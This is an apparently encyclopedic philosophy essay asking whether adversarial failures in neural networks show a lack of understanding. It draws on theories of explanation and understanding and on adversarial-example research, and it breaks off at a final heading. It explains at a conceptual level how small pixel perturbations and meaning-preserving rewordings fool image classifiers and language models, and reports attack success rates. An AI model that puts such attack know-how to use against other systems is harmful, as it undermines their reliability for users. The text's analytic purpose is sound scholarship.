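# Does understanding require robustness to adversarial inputs?

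## What does the argument from adversarial failure to lack of understanding claim?

In epistemology and the philosophy of science, to understand something is to see how it works or why it happened, not just to know that it did. Robustness is the ability to keep performing well when conditions change. A neural network, a computer program that learns from examples by adjusting a very large number of numerical weights, can label thousands of ordinary photographs correctly and then mislabel one of them after a change too slight for a person to notice. Some researchers infer that the network never understood what it was labelling. This inference holds only if understanding requires success on inputs that an opponent has chosen to cause failure. If understanding requires only success across variation that arises without anyone trying to cause failure, the network may understand what it labels and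 still make this kind of mistake.

### Kinds of understanding

In *Understanding*, the philosopher Stephen Grimm (2009) sorts claims of understanding by what follows the verb. Mary can understand *that* her class starts in an hour, which is little more than knowing it. She can also understand the New York City subway system, or understand why a cup of coffee spilled. These last two cases interest philosophers more.

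Understanding a system or subject matter, such as the subway, is called objectual understanding. According to Grimm, it means seeing how the parts of the system relate to and depend on one another. Someone could recite every route and the subway's whole history without knowing which trains would stop if one junction closed.

Understanding-why concerns a single fact. In Grimm's example, a woman's knee knocks a café table, her coffee spills, and a customer who sees the knock understands why it spilled. Most philosophers hold that understanding-why requires getting the cause right. In an example from Duncan Pritchard, used in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, a man who blames an arsonist for burning down his house, when faulty wiring caused the fire, does not understand why the house burned down.

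Grimm concludes that a person can know what caused an event without understanding why it happened. Suppose a reliable friend reports that the coffee spilled because someone knocked the table. The listener now knows the cause, but may still be unable to tell whether a harder knock would also have spilled the coffee, or whether the cup would have stayed upright had nobody touched the table. Philosophers call what the listener lacks a "grasp" of the explanation, which requires more than believing true statements about it.

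In both the subway and the coffee examples, the person who understands sees what depends on what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes a family of views on which the objects of understanding are dependence relations, of which causation is one kind, and it quotes Robert Nozick's idea that understanding places a thing in a network of possibilities. This is why "what if" questions, which concern things that did not happen, are a natural test of understanding. Adversarial inputs also concern such things, in a way, since hardly anyone would meet one unless somebody had made it, so it is tempting to treat the two as a single test.

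Understanding also comes in degrees. Catherine Elgin, in an example discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that a second-grader who thinks humans descended from apes has some understanding of evolution, though less than a biologist. *Explicating objectual understanding* includes degrees in its definition. A person must first be sufficiently committed to a theory of the subject. She then understands the subject better the more she can use the theory, the better it fits the facts, and the better her reasons for accepting it. So anyone who argues that a failure shows a lack of understanding has to explain why it doesn't just show a lower degree of understanding.

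### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that somebody has chosen or altered to make a particular system fail, even though the correct answer is unchanged or obvious. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first described such inputs for neural image classifiers. They started from a picture that a network labelled correctly and used an optimisation procedure to search for the smallest change to its pixels that would produce a wrong label of their choice. The search succeeded on every picture they tried. AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich" after changes that averaged less than 1% of the range from black to white.

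The comparison with random noise matters more for the argument about understanding. On pictures of handwritten digits, deliberately chosen changes of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise of 0.1, a larger disturbance, caused that network no errors. Even with noise of size 1, which left the digits hardly readable to people, the network was 51% accurate. The damage therefore depends mostly on the direction of the change rather than its size, and someone has to look for that direction. Many of the altered pictures also fooled other networks with different designs or different training data, so the weakness was not an accident of one training run.

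Current models remain vulnerable to adversarial inputs. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) tested subtly altered images on three commercial models that accept both text and images: GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The alterations made the models describe a different scene in 64–97% of 100 trials, depending on the model and the version of the attack. Classifiers trained specifically to resist such changes do better but are far from immune. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists results for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The most robust classifier it lists for that set labels 93.6% of ordinary pictures correctly, but only 75.28% under attack.

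### The argument in premises

The step from these failures to a verdict on the networks came early. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took the first results to suggest that classifiers with excellent test scores are not learning the "true underlying concepts" that settle the right label. They compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village, a row of handsome fronts with nothing behind them. With understanding in the place of concepts, the argument is this:

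1. A system understands a subject matter, or why something is so, only if its performance on that matter is robust.
2. The system fails on adversarial inputs that concern that matter.
3. Therefore the system does not understand it.

The conclusion follows if the robustness in premise 1 includes success on the inputs in premise 2, but it is unclear whether it does. Premise 1 could refer to average-case robustness, which means success on most inputs, weighted by how likely they are. The premise is then easy to accept, since someone who gets most ordinary questions about the subway wrong doesn't understand the subway. But a system can be robust in this sense and fail on every adversarial input, because such inputs almost never occur naturally, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Premise 1 could instead refer to worst-case robustness, which means success on every input in a stated set, however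 unlikely. If the set includes the adversarial inputs, the conclusion follows, but premise 1 becomes a strong claim about understanding that needs its own argument. Accepting premise 1 in the average-case sense and then drawing the conclusion that requires the worst-case sense is equivocation.

Much of the wider debate about machine understanding takes this form. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) describes one side asking how models could succeed as they do without genuine understanding, and the other asking how they could fail as they do if they had any. Freeborn notes that there is no agreed framework for what understanding is. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), such disputes often arise less from the data than from different assumptions about which criteria are necessary. Likewise, two people can accept every published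 attack rate and still disagree about 3 because they disagree about premise 1.

Premise 2 is better supported, though some reported attacks support it more than others, because an attack must leave the correct answer unchanged. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), GPT-5.5 no longer accepted a picture and its caption as a match in 45% of about 1,000 cases, after very small changes to the picture and the replacement of one word in the caption. The attack doesn't restrict what the new word means, so "no match" was probably the right answer in some of those cases. The attacks in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) test the premise better because they reword a question while preserving its meaning. They reduced the accuracy of the language model Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite from 100% to as low as 76% on sets of 100 questions.

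The argument also depends on which task the system fails. Naming what is in a picture, as an image classifier does, is a different task from explaining why something is so or tracing how the parts of a system depend on one another. Goodfellow and colleagues drew a conclusion about concepts, but Grimm leaves the understanding of concepts and word meanings out of his account as a possibly separate topic. So someone who argues from mislabelled animal photographs to a lack of understanding of, say, biology has to explain how recognising animals in pictures bears on understanding biology. Failures on reworded questions need less explanation of this kind, because the questions are already about the subject.

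Goodfellow and colleagues were criticizing what training had produced so far, which is a milder claim than the Potemkin comparison suggests. Later in the same paper, they call the criticism of deep networks as vulnerable "somewhat misguided". They point out that a network with enough units can represent a function that resists such changes, but that ordinary training does not require it to learn one.

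### Four kinds of counterfactual robustness

A counterfactual is a statement about what would be true if something were different. Between them, writers on understanding and writers on machine learning use the phrase "counterfactual robustness" for at least four properties.

One kind of breadth belongs to the relation in the world. Knocking a table spills the coffee whether a knee, an elbow or a dog knocks it, but not if the cup has a tight lid. Philosophers of science call this property invariance, meaning that a generalisation continues to hold under some range of interventions. An intervention is a change that sets one variable directly and affects others only through it. Breadth in this sense is a fact about tables and cups, and it doesn't depend on anyone understanding spills.

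A person who understands a spill can also answer a range of questions, each about a different possible spill. The customer in the café can say what would have happened with a harder knock or with no knock. A waiter with years of practice may also be able to say what would have happened with a fuller cup or a heavier saucer.

Stability of performance is a separate property. It means giving the same correct answer to a question when only its presentation changes, for example when it comes in small print, in a noisy room, in clumsy wording, or with a few pixels of the picture made slightly brighter or darker.

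Finally, the way a person learned the truth can be more or less safe from error. Imagine a visitor who takes the only correct subway map from a rack of misprints. Her picture of the system is right, but it could very easily have been wrong. Edmund Gettier made such cases famous in 1963 with examples of people who have good reasons for a belief that is true only by luck, and most philosophers deny that these people have knowledge. Grimm (2006) argues in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* that this kind of luck can spoil understanding too. Nearly every major epistemologist who had written on the question by then had taken the opposite view. Because the question concerns how the understanding came about, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses it in a separate section from grasp.

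It is possible to have one of these properties without the other. A student who can answer any "what if" question about the subway, but only when someone reads it aloud slowly, has a wide range of answers but poor stability. A program that recognises a single question, however garbled it is, and always returns the same stored reply is very stable but has almost no range. The visitor with the lucky map may match a resident in both range and stability.

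Adversarial inputs directly test whether performance is stable. When Szegedy and colleagues altered a picture of a handwritten digit, they changed the network's input but not the digit, the right answer or the network's earlier training. We cannot tell from this failure alone how many "what if" questions the network could answer, and we learn nothing from it about the breadth of a relation in the world. Tampering with the material a system learns from is a different attack, which would threaten safe learning instead. So if premise 1 is appealing because we think understanding means being able to answer many "what if" questions, the argument is missing a step that connects the range of answers to stability.

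### Average-case and worst-case robustness

Stability can itself mean two things, depending on who picks the changes. Let $f$ be a system that returns an answer $f(x)$ for each input $x$, let $y$ be the correct answer, and let $D$ be the distribution from which inputs ordinarily come. The expression $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement inside the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The average error is the share of ordinary inputs that the system gets wrong:

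$$R_{\text{avg}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,\mathbf{1}[f(x)\neq y]\,\big]$$

For the worst-case error, let $\Delta$ be a set of allowed changes $\delta$, for example all changes that move no pixel by more than a small amount $\epsilon$. An input now counts as an error if *any* allowed change makes the system fail on it:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathbf{1}[f(x+\delta)\neq y]\Big]$$

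If $\Delta$ includes making no change, the worst-case error is at least as large as the average error, and it can be much larger. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports a standard network with 94.78% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and 0% under attack, so its average error is about 5% and its worst-case error is 100%.

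The "robust accuracy" that engineers publish is $1-R_{\text{worst}}$, which takes the worst change for each picture and then averages over pictures. It is therefore a weaker measure than strict worst-case robustness, which requires success on every input in the set. That would mean a robust accuracy of 100%, well above the 75.28% of Bunzel's best CIFAR-10 classifier. A defender of premise 1 must either demand perfection or name a threshold that allows some adversarial failures. Nobody can try every change in $\Delta$, so testers run several attack programs and count the pictures on which all of them fail. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this gives only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may exist. Such tests can therefore disprove strict worst-case robustness with a single successful attack, but they can't prove it.

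The choice between ordinary and robust accuracy can change which system looks better. The network with 94.78% ordinary accuracy and no robust accuracy is slightly ahead of Bunzel's best robust classifier, which has 93.6% ordinary accuracy, on the first measure and far behind on the second. Bunzel compares 186 robust classifiers with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design in four test settings, and finds average losses of ordinary accuracy from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points. With present methods, a system that comes closer to meeting a worst-case condition on understanding usually gets more ordinary cases wrong.

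Worst-case robustness also has no meaning until someone specifies $\Delta$. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, took four of the strongest robust classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The best of them has 79.7% ordinary accuracy and 62.3% against small pixel changes. They searched an image generator, rather than altering photographs, for pictures to which two classifiers confidently gave different labels, and asked 60 people to choose between the labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time, which is chance, but two classifiers that always disagree must average 50% between them. The results for 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in making the pictures are more informative. They agreed with participants on 67.3% of judgements, while participants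 agreed with each other on 81.3%. Classifiers trained against one set of changes still often failed, at least by human standards, on inputs chosen in another way.

A small artificial example shows where the gap between the two kinds of error can come from. Suppose a classifier has 10,000 inputs, each a number such as the brightness of a pixel. It multiplies each input by a weight of either 0.01 or -0.01, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if it is below. A picture of a cat scores 5. Suppose we then change each of the picture's inputs by 0.06, either up or down.

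An opponent who knows the weights lowers every input with a positive weight and raises every input with a negative one. Each change takes $0.01\times 0.06=0.0006$ off the score, and the 10,000 changes all pull the same way:

$$10{,}000\times 0.01\times 0.06=6$$

The score falls from 5 to −1 and the answer becomes "dog".

If instead a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down, most of the changes cancel. The average shift is zero, and its standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, is

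$$\sqrt{10{,}000}\times 0.01\times 0.06=0.06$$

Flipping the answer would take a downward shift of more than 5, or about 83 standard deviations. At least 9,167 of the 10,000 coin tosses would have to go against the weights, when the expected number is 5,000, give or take about 50. The probability of that is below 1 in $10^{1500}$. On this one picture, the same classifier therefore has an effectively zero error averaged over random changes of size 0.06 and a worst-case error of 1 over changes of up to 0.06. If the cat had scored 7, no allowed change could have flipped the answer.

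The example follows the reasoning of Goodfellow and colleagues, who showed that the shift an opponent can produce in such a classifier's output equals the size of the change to each input times the average size of the weights times the number of inputs. This shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while a random shift grows only with the square root, so the difference is large for pictures, which have many inputs. They also tested a real linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6%. Moving every pixel by 0.25 in the least favourable direction raised the error to 99%.

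It is unclear whether the same arithmetic explains the failures of deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks behave in an unusually non-linear way in the directions that attacks take, which contradicts the linear account. Gorton and Lewis (2025) say in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that the field still has no consensus on the mechanism. The toy classifier, which is simple enough to check by hand, shows only that a system can have near-perfect average-case robustness and still fail completely in the worst case.

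### Constitutive conditions and evidence

The words "only if" in premise 1 can also be read as making a stronger claim than its supporters intend. A constitutive condition on understanding is one without which there is no understanding. Getting the cause right is plausibly such a condition on understanding why something happened. If the wiring started the fire, a man who blames an arsonist does not understand why his house burned down, however fluently he explains it.

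Evidence of understanding is different, because understanding can be present without it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines a student who says she thought she understood a subject until her latest grade suggested otherwise. The grade gives her good reason to change her mind, but understanding chemistry does not consist in getting good grades in it, and she may have done badly because she was ill on the day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Henk de Regt's similar argument that the feeling of understanding, the "aha!" moment, is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, though people still treat it as a sign.

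The difference shows up in how much a single failure can establish. Write $U$ for "the system understands" and $F$ for "the system fails on this adversarial input". By Bayes' rule, the odds of understanding after the failure are the odds before it times a ratio:

$$\frac{P(U\mid F)}{P(\neg U\mid F)}=\frac{P(U)}{P(\neg U)}\times\frac{P(F\mid U)}{P(F\mid \neg U)}$$

If success on this input is part of what understanding is, then $P(F\mid U)$, the probability that a system with understanding fails, is zero, and one failure shows that the system does not understand, however likely understanding seemed beforehand. If success is only evidence of understanding, the weight of a failure depends on how often systems with understanding would fail in the same way, compared with systems without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of systems without understanding would fail and 30% of those with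 it would too. A failure would then lower the probability that the system understands from, say, 50% to 25%. If both groups would fail equally often, the failure is not evidence either way.

To reach 3 as a strict conclusion, someone has to defend premise 1 as both a worst-case and a constitutive condition. People who find the argument persuasive may well have a weaker claim in mind, that a system which fails under slight changes probably had no understanding to begin with. That suspicion is reasonable, but supporting it requires estimates of the two failure rates, which the attack rates alone do not provide.

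The two readings also have different implications for how to fix the network. Suppose engineers train it on adversarial pictures until the attacks stop working. If stability under attack is part of understanding, they have supplied something that was missing. If stability is only a sign of understanding, the training may have made it a less reliable sign, just as drilling a student on past chemistry exams can raise the grade while making it a poorer measure of whether the student understands chemistry.

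## Does grasping what depends on what require adversarial robustness?

The argument from adversarial failure still needs a reason why being able to answer many "what if" questions must include answering them correctly when an opponent tampers with how they are presented. Accounts that define understanding as a grasp of what depends on what are the obvious place to look for one, since they already require people to be right about things that never happened. These accounts draw heavily on the work of the philosopher James Woodward, who wrote about explanation rather than understanding.

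### Explanation and "what if" questions

Suppose someone heats a gas in a rigid sealed container and its pressure rises. *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (Woodward, 2000) argues that the ideal gas law explains the new pressure because we can also use it to work out what the pressure would have been at another temperature or in a container of another size. Carl Hempel's older theory required only that we can deduce the outcome from a law and the circumstances. But no man who takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, so we can deduce that Mr Jones, who takes them, will not become pregnant. That deduction doesn't explain why he does not become pregnant, because he would not have become pregnant without the pills either.

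The changes that matter to Woodward are interventions. In one of his examples, falling air pressure causes both storms and low barometer readings, so the two occur together. To test whether the reading explains the storms, he imagines moving the dial to random positions and driving a nail through it to hold it there. The storms would come and go as before, so the reading does not explain them. Woodward's definition of an intervention does not mention people or their purposes, and a natural process can qualify. His theory therefore gives no special importance to whether an opponent chose the change.

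Woodward's minimum requirement is that a generalisation continue to hold under at least some interventions on the variables that appear in it. He says explicitly that it need not hold under all of them. Continuing to hold when *other* things change is not enough. His example is the generalisation that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 were dimes. This would have stayed true if Mars had been elsewhere in its orbit, but it fails under the relevant intervention, because putting a penny in Clinton's pocket does not turn it into a dime.

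Above this minimum, explanations can be better or worse. Woodward borrows an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo about the relation between how far a driver presses the accelerator and how fast the car goes. A hill or a headwind disrupts this relation, and so does stamping on the pedal hard enough to break it. Woodward thinks the relation can still explain the car's speed within the range where it holds, although the explanation is shallow.

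### A spring with an elastic limit

A spring shows the same thing with simpler numbers, which are invented here. By Hooke's law, the force $F$ on a spring equals its stiffness $k$ times the distance $x$ by which it stretches:

$$F=kx$$

Suppose the spring's stiffness is 200 newtons (N) per metre. A weight of 10 N then stretches it by 10/200 = 0.05 metres, or 5 cm. Suppose also that Hooke's law holds up to an elastic limit of 20 N, beyond which the metal deforms permanently. By Hooke's law, a weight of 30 N would stretch the spring by 15 cm. The weight actually stretches it by, say, 21 cm, and the spring doesn't return to its old length afterwards.

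Hooke's law still explains why the 10 N weight stretched the spring by 5 cm. We can use it to calculate correctly that 12 N would have stretched the spring by 6 cm and 4 N by 2 cm. We would not give up this explanation on learning that the law fails at 30 N.

Within its range, the law passes a worst-case test. An opponent who can hang any weight up to 20 N on the spring will not find one that breaks the law, but without that limit, the opponent can simply choose a heavier weight that does. Demanding worst-case robustness is therefore absurd here unless the set of allowed changes is limited.

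Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, argue that an explanation is deeper when this range is wider. They mean the range of changes to the thing being explained, not the number of other things the generalisation covers. Joining Hooke's law to a gas law would produce a statement about more things, but it would not further explain why the spring stretched.

The explanation does get deeper if we include something that the simpler law took for granted. For a given wire and width of coil, the stiffness of a spring is inversely proportional to its number of coils $n$. If our spring has 50 coils, then, with $x$ in metres,

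$$x=\frac{nF}{10{,}000}$$

This gives the same 5 cm for 10 N. It also correctly gives 2.5 cm for the same weight if we cut the spring down to 25 coils, whereas Hooke's law with a fixed stiffness of 200 would still give 5 cm. Hitchcock and Woodward suggest that this may be the most fundamental way for one explanation to be deeper than another. They also note that depth can conflict with accuracy. A rough formula for a plant's height, fitted to how much water and fertiliser it gets, may predict better than a deep theory of plant growth.

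### The closest thing to a worst-case condition

One of Hitchcock and Woodward's suggestions does look like a worst-case condition. They introduce it with a doctored version of Galileo's law of falling bodies, and we can doctor Hooke's law in the same way. With $F$ in newtons and $x$ in centimetres, let the rule be

$$x=\frac{F}{2}+(F-10)(F-12)(F-15)$$

At 10, 12 and 15 N the second term is zero, so the rule gives the correct 5, 6 and 7.5 cm. But at 11 N it gives 9.5 cm instead of 5.5, and at 13 N it gives 0.5 cm instead of 6.5. If the actual weight is 10 N, the rule holds under two interventions, changing the weight to 12 N and changing it to 15 N. That seems to meet the minimum, yet the rule explains nothing. Hitchcock and Woodward therefore suggest that a generalisation should hold under *all* interventions that move the variables to values in some neighbourhood of the actual ones.

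Likewise, a person who believed the doctored rule would be right about three weights and badly wrong about the weights in between, and we would not say that she understood the spring. So understanding the spring does require answers without gaps. But we don't need an opponent to find the gaps, because almost any weight picked at random would reveal her mistake.

The demand is also weaker than it looks, because "some neighbourhood" can be very small. Take again the toy classifier that gives a picture of a cat a score of 5. An opponent who can move each input by 0.06 makes it answer "dog". But an opponent limited to changes below 0.05 can't do so, because even changes of exactly 0.05 would lower the score by only

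$$10{,}000\times 0.01\times 0.05=5$$

So the cat picture has a neighbourhood in which the classifier gets every altered picture right. The same is true of any network whose scores vary continuously with its input, on any picture where the correct label scores higher than every other label. If we applied Hitchcock and Woodward's condition word for word to inputs, even the most fragile of these networks would satisfy it. To rule them out, we would have to set a minimum size for the neighbourhood, and the theory of explanation doesn't provide one.

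### Changing the spring and changing the question

Applying the condition to inputs also means testing a different kind of change. For Hitchcock and Woodward, an intervention tests a generalisation only if the generalisation implies that the outcome would change. An adversarial change to a picture, however, must leave the correct answer the same. Replacing the 10 N weight with a 12 N weight changes the correct answer from 5 to 6 cm, but smudging the label on the weight changes nothing about the spring, so the correct answer is still 5 cm.

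Suppose a student reads a smudged "10 N" as "16 N" and answers that the spring will stretch by 8 cm. Her answer is wrong, but 8 cm is the correct stretch for 16 N, so the mistake gives us no reason to doubt that she knows how the stretch depends on the weight.

We usually can't separate reading from reasoning this neatly in a neural network, because the same parameters may contribute to both, but the pattern of errors could still help. If the network's answers under attack still fit Hooke's law for some other weight, the attack has probably only changed which weight the network responds to. If the network starts to answer that heavier weights stretch the spring less, the attack has disrupted its use of the relation between weight and stretch, at least during the attack. A published attack rate doesn't distinguish these two cases, because it only measures how often the answers are wrong.

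Someone who wants a robustness condition could reply that we should apply Woodward's theory to the thinker, with the student's answer as the outcome and the weight on the spring as its cause. The generalisation that she answers with the weight divided by 200 then has its own range, and it fails when someone smudges the label. This seems to me a legitimate use of the theory, but the theory allows a generalisation to explain even if it fails outside some range. The accelerator explains the speed of the car even though a hard enough stamp would break the pedal. By the same standard, the weight on the spring explains the student's answers even though a smudge could mislead her.

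Hitchcock and Woodward discuss an even closer parallel. More water makes a plant grow taller, but not if it comes from a high-pressure hose that damages the plant. They conclude that the formula relating water to height has a restricted range and that one that held however the water arrived would be better, but not that the amount of water fails to explain the plant's height. So if we treat a smudged label like the hose, a student no smudge could mislead would have an advantage over one who needs clear labels, but both would meet the minimum.

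### Grimm on knowing causes

A book can contain Woodward's kind of explanation without anyone understanding it. In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Grimm tries to say what a person must do with such an explanation to understand it. He defends the old view that to understand why something happened is to know its cause. He starts from an objection based on another version of Pritchard's house fire example, in which the fire chief tells the family's young son that faulty wiring caused the fire. Pritchard thinks the boy now knows the cause but doesn't understand why the house burned down, because he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire.

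Grimm replies that there are two ways to know a cause. The boy might just accept what the chief told him, or he might grasp how the wiring and the fire are related, which for Grimm means seeing how changes in one "would lead (or fail to lead)" to a change in the other. Grimm compares this with arithmetic, where we can accept that 207 + 86 = 293 because we trust a calculator, or see for ourselves that the sum could not be anything else. If the boy sees that the house would still be standing had the wiring been sound, he has some understanding of the fire, though much less than the chief.

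Grimm says the same about a cook whose eyes water when he chops onions. The cook understands why, but a chemist who knows which sulphur compounds are responsible understands it better. The chemist can also say that another vegetable with the same compounds would have the same effect. Grimm argues that if we denied the cook any understanding, we would have no good reason to accept the chemist's knowledge as enough, and we might have to require everyone to know basic physics.

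So Grimm requires only a tiny range at the bottom of the scale, where the boy gets some credit for answering a single "what if" question. Grimm writes that people who grasp a relation will "characteristically" be able to answer a variety of such questions, and that some can answer many more than others. He also grants in a note that our sense of how things might have been is fallible, although the error he has in mind is seeming to see a relation that isn't there.

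To turn this into a robustness condition, we would have to add that a person grasps a relation only if no wording of the question could make her get it wrong. We might ask the boy, "If the wiring had not been free of faults, would the house not have failed to burn?" The correct answer is yes, but he might easily say no. A minute later he tells his friends that with good wires they would still have a house, and he correctly answers that there would have been no electrical fire if the power had been off all week. With the added premise, we would have to say that he doesn't grasp the connection between the wiring and the fire, and find another explanation for why he gets the plain questions right. He might have memorised one sentence from the chief, but that becomes less believable with each new question he answers. It is much simpler to say that he grasps the connection and got lost in the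 negatives.

Grimm's phrase "or fail to lead" may give a defender of the condition a better argument, because adversarial changes are changes that should make no difference. In *Relevance, Not Invariance, Explanatoriness, Not Manipulability*, Imbert (2013) even measures the depth of an explanation by the range of circumstances it identifies as leaving the outcome unchanged.

### Dellsén on dependency models

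Grimm's examples are about why a single thing happened, but Dellsén's *Beyond Explanation* is about understanding a whole phenomenon, such as an atom or an economy. His central notion is a dependency model, which represents what depends on what in a system and what doesn't. A simple example is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. On his definition, a person understands a phenomenon if and only if she grasps a "sufficiently accurate and comprehensive" dependency model of it, or of the parts that matter in the context. The more accurate and comprehensive the model, the better she understands the phenomenon.

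A model is accurate if it doesn't misrepresent the dependence relations and comprehensive if it doesn't leave them out. A model of the spring with arrows from both the weight and the number of coils is more comprehensive than a model with only the weight. Adding an arrow from the spring's colour would make the model less accurate. It can be worth giving up some of one quality to gain more of the other, which is how Dellsén explains why simplified models can improve our understanding.

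How good the model has to be and what it has to cover depend on context. Understanding human mating means something different to a physician than to an ecologist. Dellsén adds that the fact that one thing does *not* depend on another counts only if it is salient. Nobody understands the 2016 US presidential election better for knowing that it did not depend on the number of grains of sand on an island in the Maldives. That would change, he says, if people somehow knew that the sand had influenced the election before.

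Accuracy and comprehensiveness measure how well a person's model matches the world, not how reliably she uses it. When the student misreads a label, her model of the spring is still as accurate and comprehensive as before. Stability could therefore be part of the definition only through the word "grasp", which Dellsén uses as a placeholder for whatever relation holds between a mind and its models. He notes that a person's grasp can be stronger or weaker but doesn't discuss this further.

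Suppose two students have learned the same correct model of the spring, but one makes mistakes when a question is clumsily worded and the other doesn't. It seems reasonable to say that the second has a firmer grasp. But if we filled the gap by saying that a person grasps a model only if she can use it under every disturbance, the first student would have no grasp at all. She would be in the same group as a student who has never heard of Hooke's law and gets even the clear questions wrong. Dellsén's account has degrees so that we can distinguish these students.

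A defender could instead appeal to context. Researchers now know that small changes to pixels can fool image classifiers, which makes such changes salient, as the sand would be if it had once influenced an election. So perhaps a good dependency model of handwritten digits has to include the fact that these changes don't affect which digit someone wrote. But this would only add one more fact to the model, and a person can know that a spatter of ink doesn't change a word and still be unable to read the word through the ink.

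### Knowing where a model stops working

Linnemann and Michels (2026) argue in *Scientific understanding as dependency-grasping* that Dellsén's two measures are not enough for scientific understanding. One of their additions comes closer to a robustness condition.

Their first objection concerns detail. The Lotka–Volterra equations describe how a prey population $x$, such as hares, and a predator population $y$, such as lynxes, change over time:

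$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\alpha x-\beta xy \qquad\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=\delta xy-\gamma y$$

Here $\alpha$ is the natural growth rate of the prey, $\beta$ is the rate at which predators eat them, $\delta$ is how much the predators increase per prey eaten, and $\gamma$ is the predators' natural death rate. A model that records only which of these things depend on which could be fully accurate and comprehensive in Dellsén's sense, even though it would not show that a rise in the number of hares leads to a later rise in the number of lynxes. Similarly, a student may know that a spring's stretch depends on the weight without knowing that doubling the weight doubles the stretch. Linnemann and Michels therefore also measure how much of the established scientific model a person's dependency model preserves.

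Their second objection is that scientists know the limits of their models. A physicist who treats a basketball as a single point with no spin knows that this is good enough for estimating the angle of a shot but not for giving advice about spin. Likewise, a physicist who applies Hooke's law to the spring would know that it stops working at 20 N. Linnemann and Michels count such knowledge towards a person's degree of scientific understanding. They also propose that nobody can gain genuine scientific understanding from a scientific model where it doesn't apply.

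In one of their examples, a biologist samples the fish in a lake with a net. She never catches fish small enough to slip through the mesh, so she can't detect them from her statistics. She understands the fish population better if she knows this. Similarly, we might expect a system with scientific understanding of its subject to take into account that its training pictures contained nothing like an attacker's. AlexNet shows no sign of doing so when it confidently labels an altered photograph "ostrich".

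But the biologist needs to know that her net misses small fish, not to be able to count them. A classifier that declined to label suspicious pictures would satisfy a condition of this kind while giving very few correct answers under attack. An attacker could then look for altered pictures that the classifier doesn't flag, so a defender of worst-case robustness would have to require that it detect *every* altered picture. Linnemann and Michels don't require this. They think it is always better to be aware of more limitations, though they suggest that the returns may diminish. They are also trying to separate scientific understanding from a layperson's, so someone who has never heard of elastic limits may still understand in the ordinary way why the spring stretched.

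### Le Bihan on navigating possibilities

Scientists often work with models that they know to be false. The ideal gas model, for example, treats molecules as having no size and not attracting each other, which isn't true of any real gas. Le Bihan, in *Enlightening falsehoods*, argues that such models still provide understanding because they describe ways the phenomena *could* arise. By her definition, a person has some "modal understanding" of phenomena if and only if that person "knows how to navigate some of the possibility space" for those phenomena. This space contains every structure of dependence relations that could produce at least some of the phenomena, in our world or another possible one, and the relations between these structures.

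At the most basic level, a person knows how one such structure would produce some of the phenomena, such as how moving molecules would produce the behaviour of a thin gas. She understands gases better if she can also compare the ideal gas with Johannes van der Waals's model, which gives molecules size and mutual attraction and fits more of the behaviour of real gases. She understands them better still if she knows what holds for every possible structure. For example, the laws of thermodynamics apply to all possible structures and rule out an ideal gas at very low temperatures.

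The word "some" makes the minimum requirement as low as Grimm's. But Le Bihan comes closer than Grimm or Dellsén to mentioning performance under pressure. The ways she lists in which the ability to navigate can show itself include answering "what if" questions, transferring a structure to new cases, and what she calls "epistemic resilience". When someone presses a resilient person with critical questions, she can defend her views by pointing to how the structure works. Le Bihan connects these items with "and/or" and says there may be others, so on her account a person could have the ability without being resilient.

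Even if understanding required resilience, resilience would still be different from stability. The program with a single stored reply is perfectly stable, but it has no resilience because it can't give any reasons. A student with poor eyesight may misread every third label and still be able to explain to a sceptical teacher why the stretch is 5 cm and not 7. The teacher's questions let her use what she knows about springs, whereas a smudged label keeps her from reading the question.

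So the premise would have to require resilience against every possible challenge, including tampering with the question. This goes too far, for the reasons that applied to the boy and the smudged label. But some adversarial challenges should count. Suppose a clever talker uses a bad argument about metal to persuade the student that a heavier weight might stretch the spring less. A physicist would have spotted the mistake. The student's understanding does seem shallow in this case, because the talker attacked her view of what depends on what and she couldn't defend it.

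Attacks that reword a question to a language model without changing its meaning are harder to classify. When such rewording led Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to wrong answers, the model may have misread some of the questions, like the student with the smudged label. Or the new wording may have changed its answers about the subject itself, as the talker changed the student's. To find out, someone would have to ask the model plainly worded follow-up questions about the same subject and check whether its answers are still consistent.

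## Do ability-based accounts of understanding require adversarial robustness?

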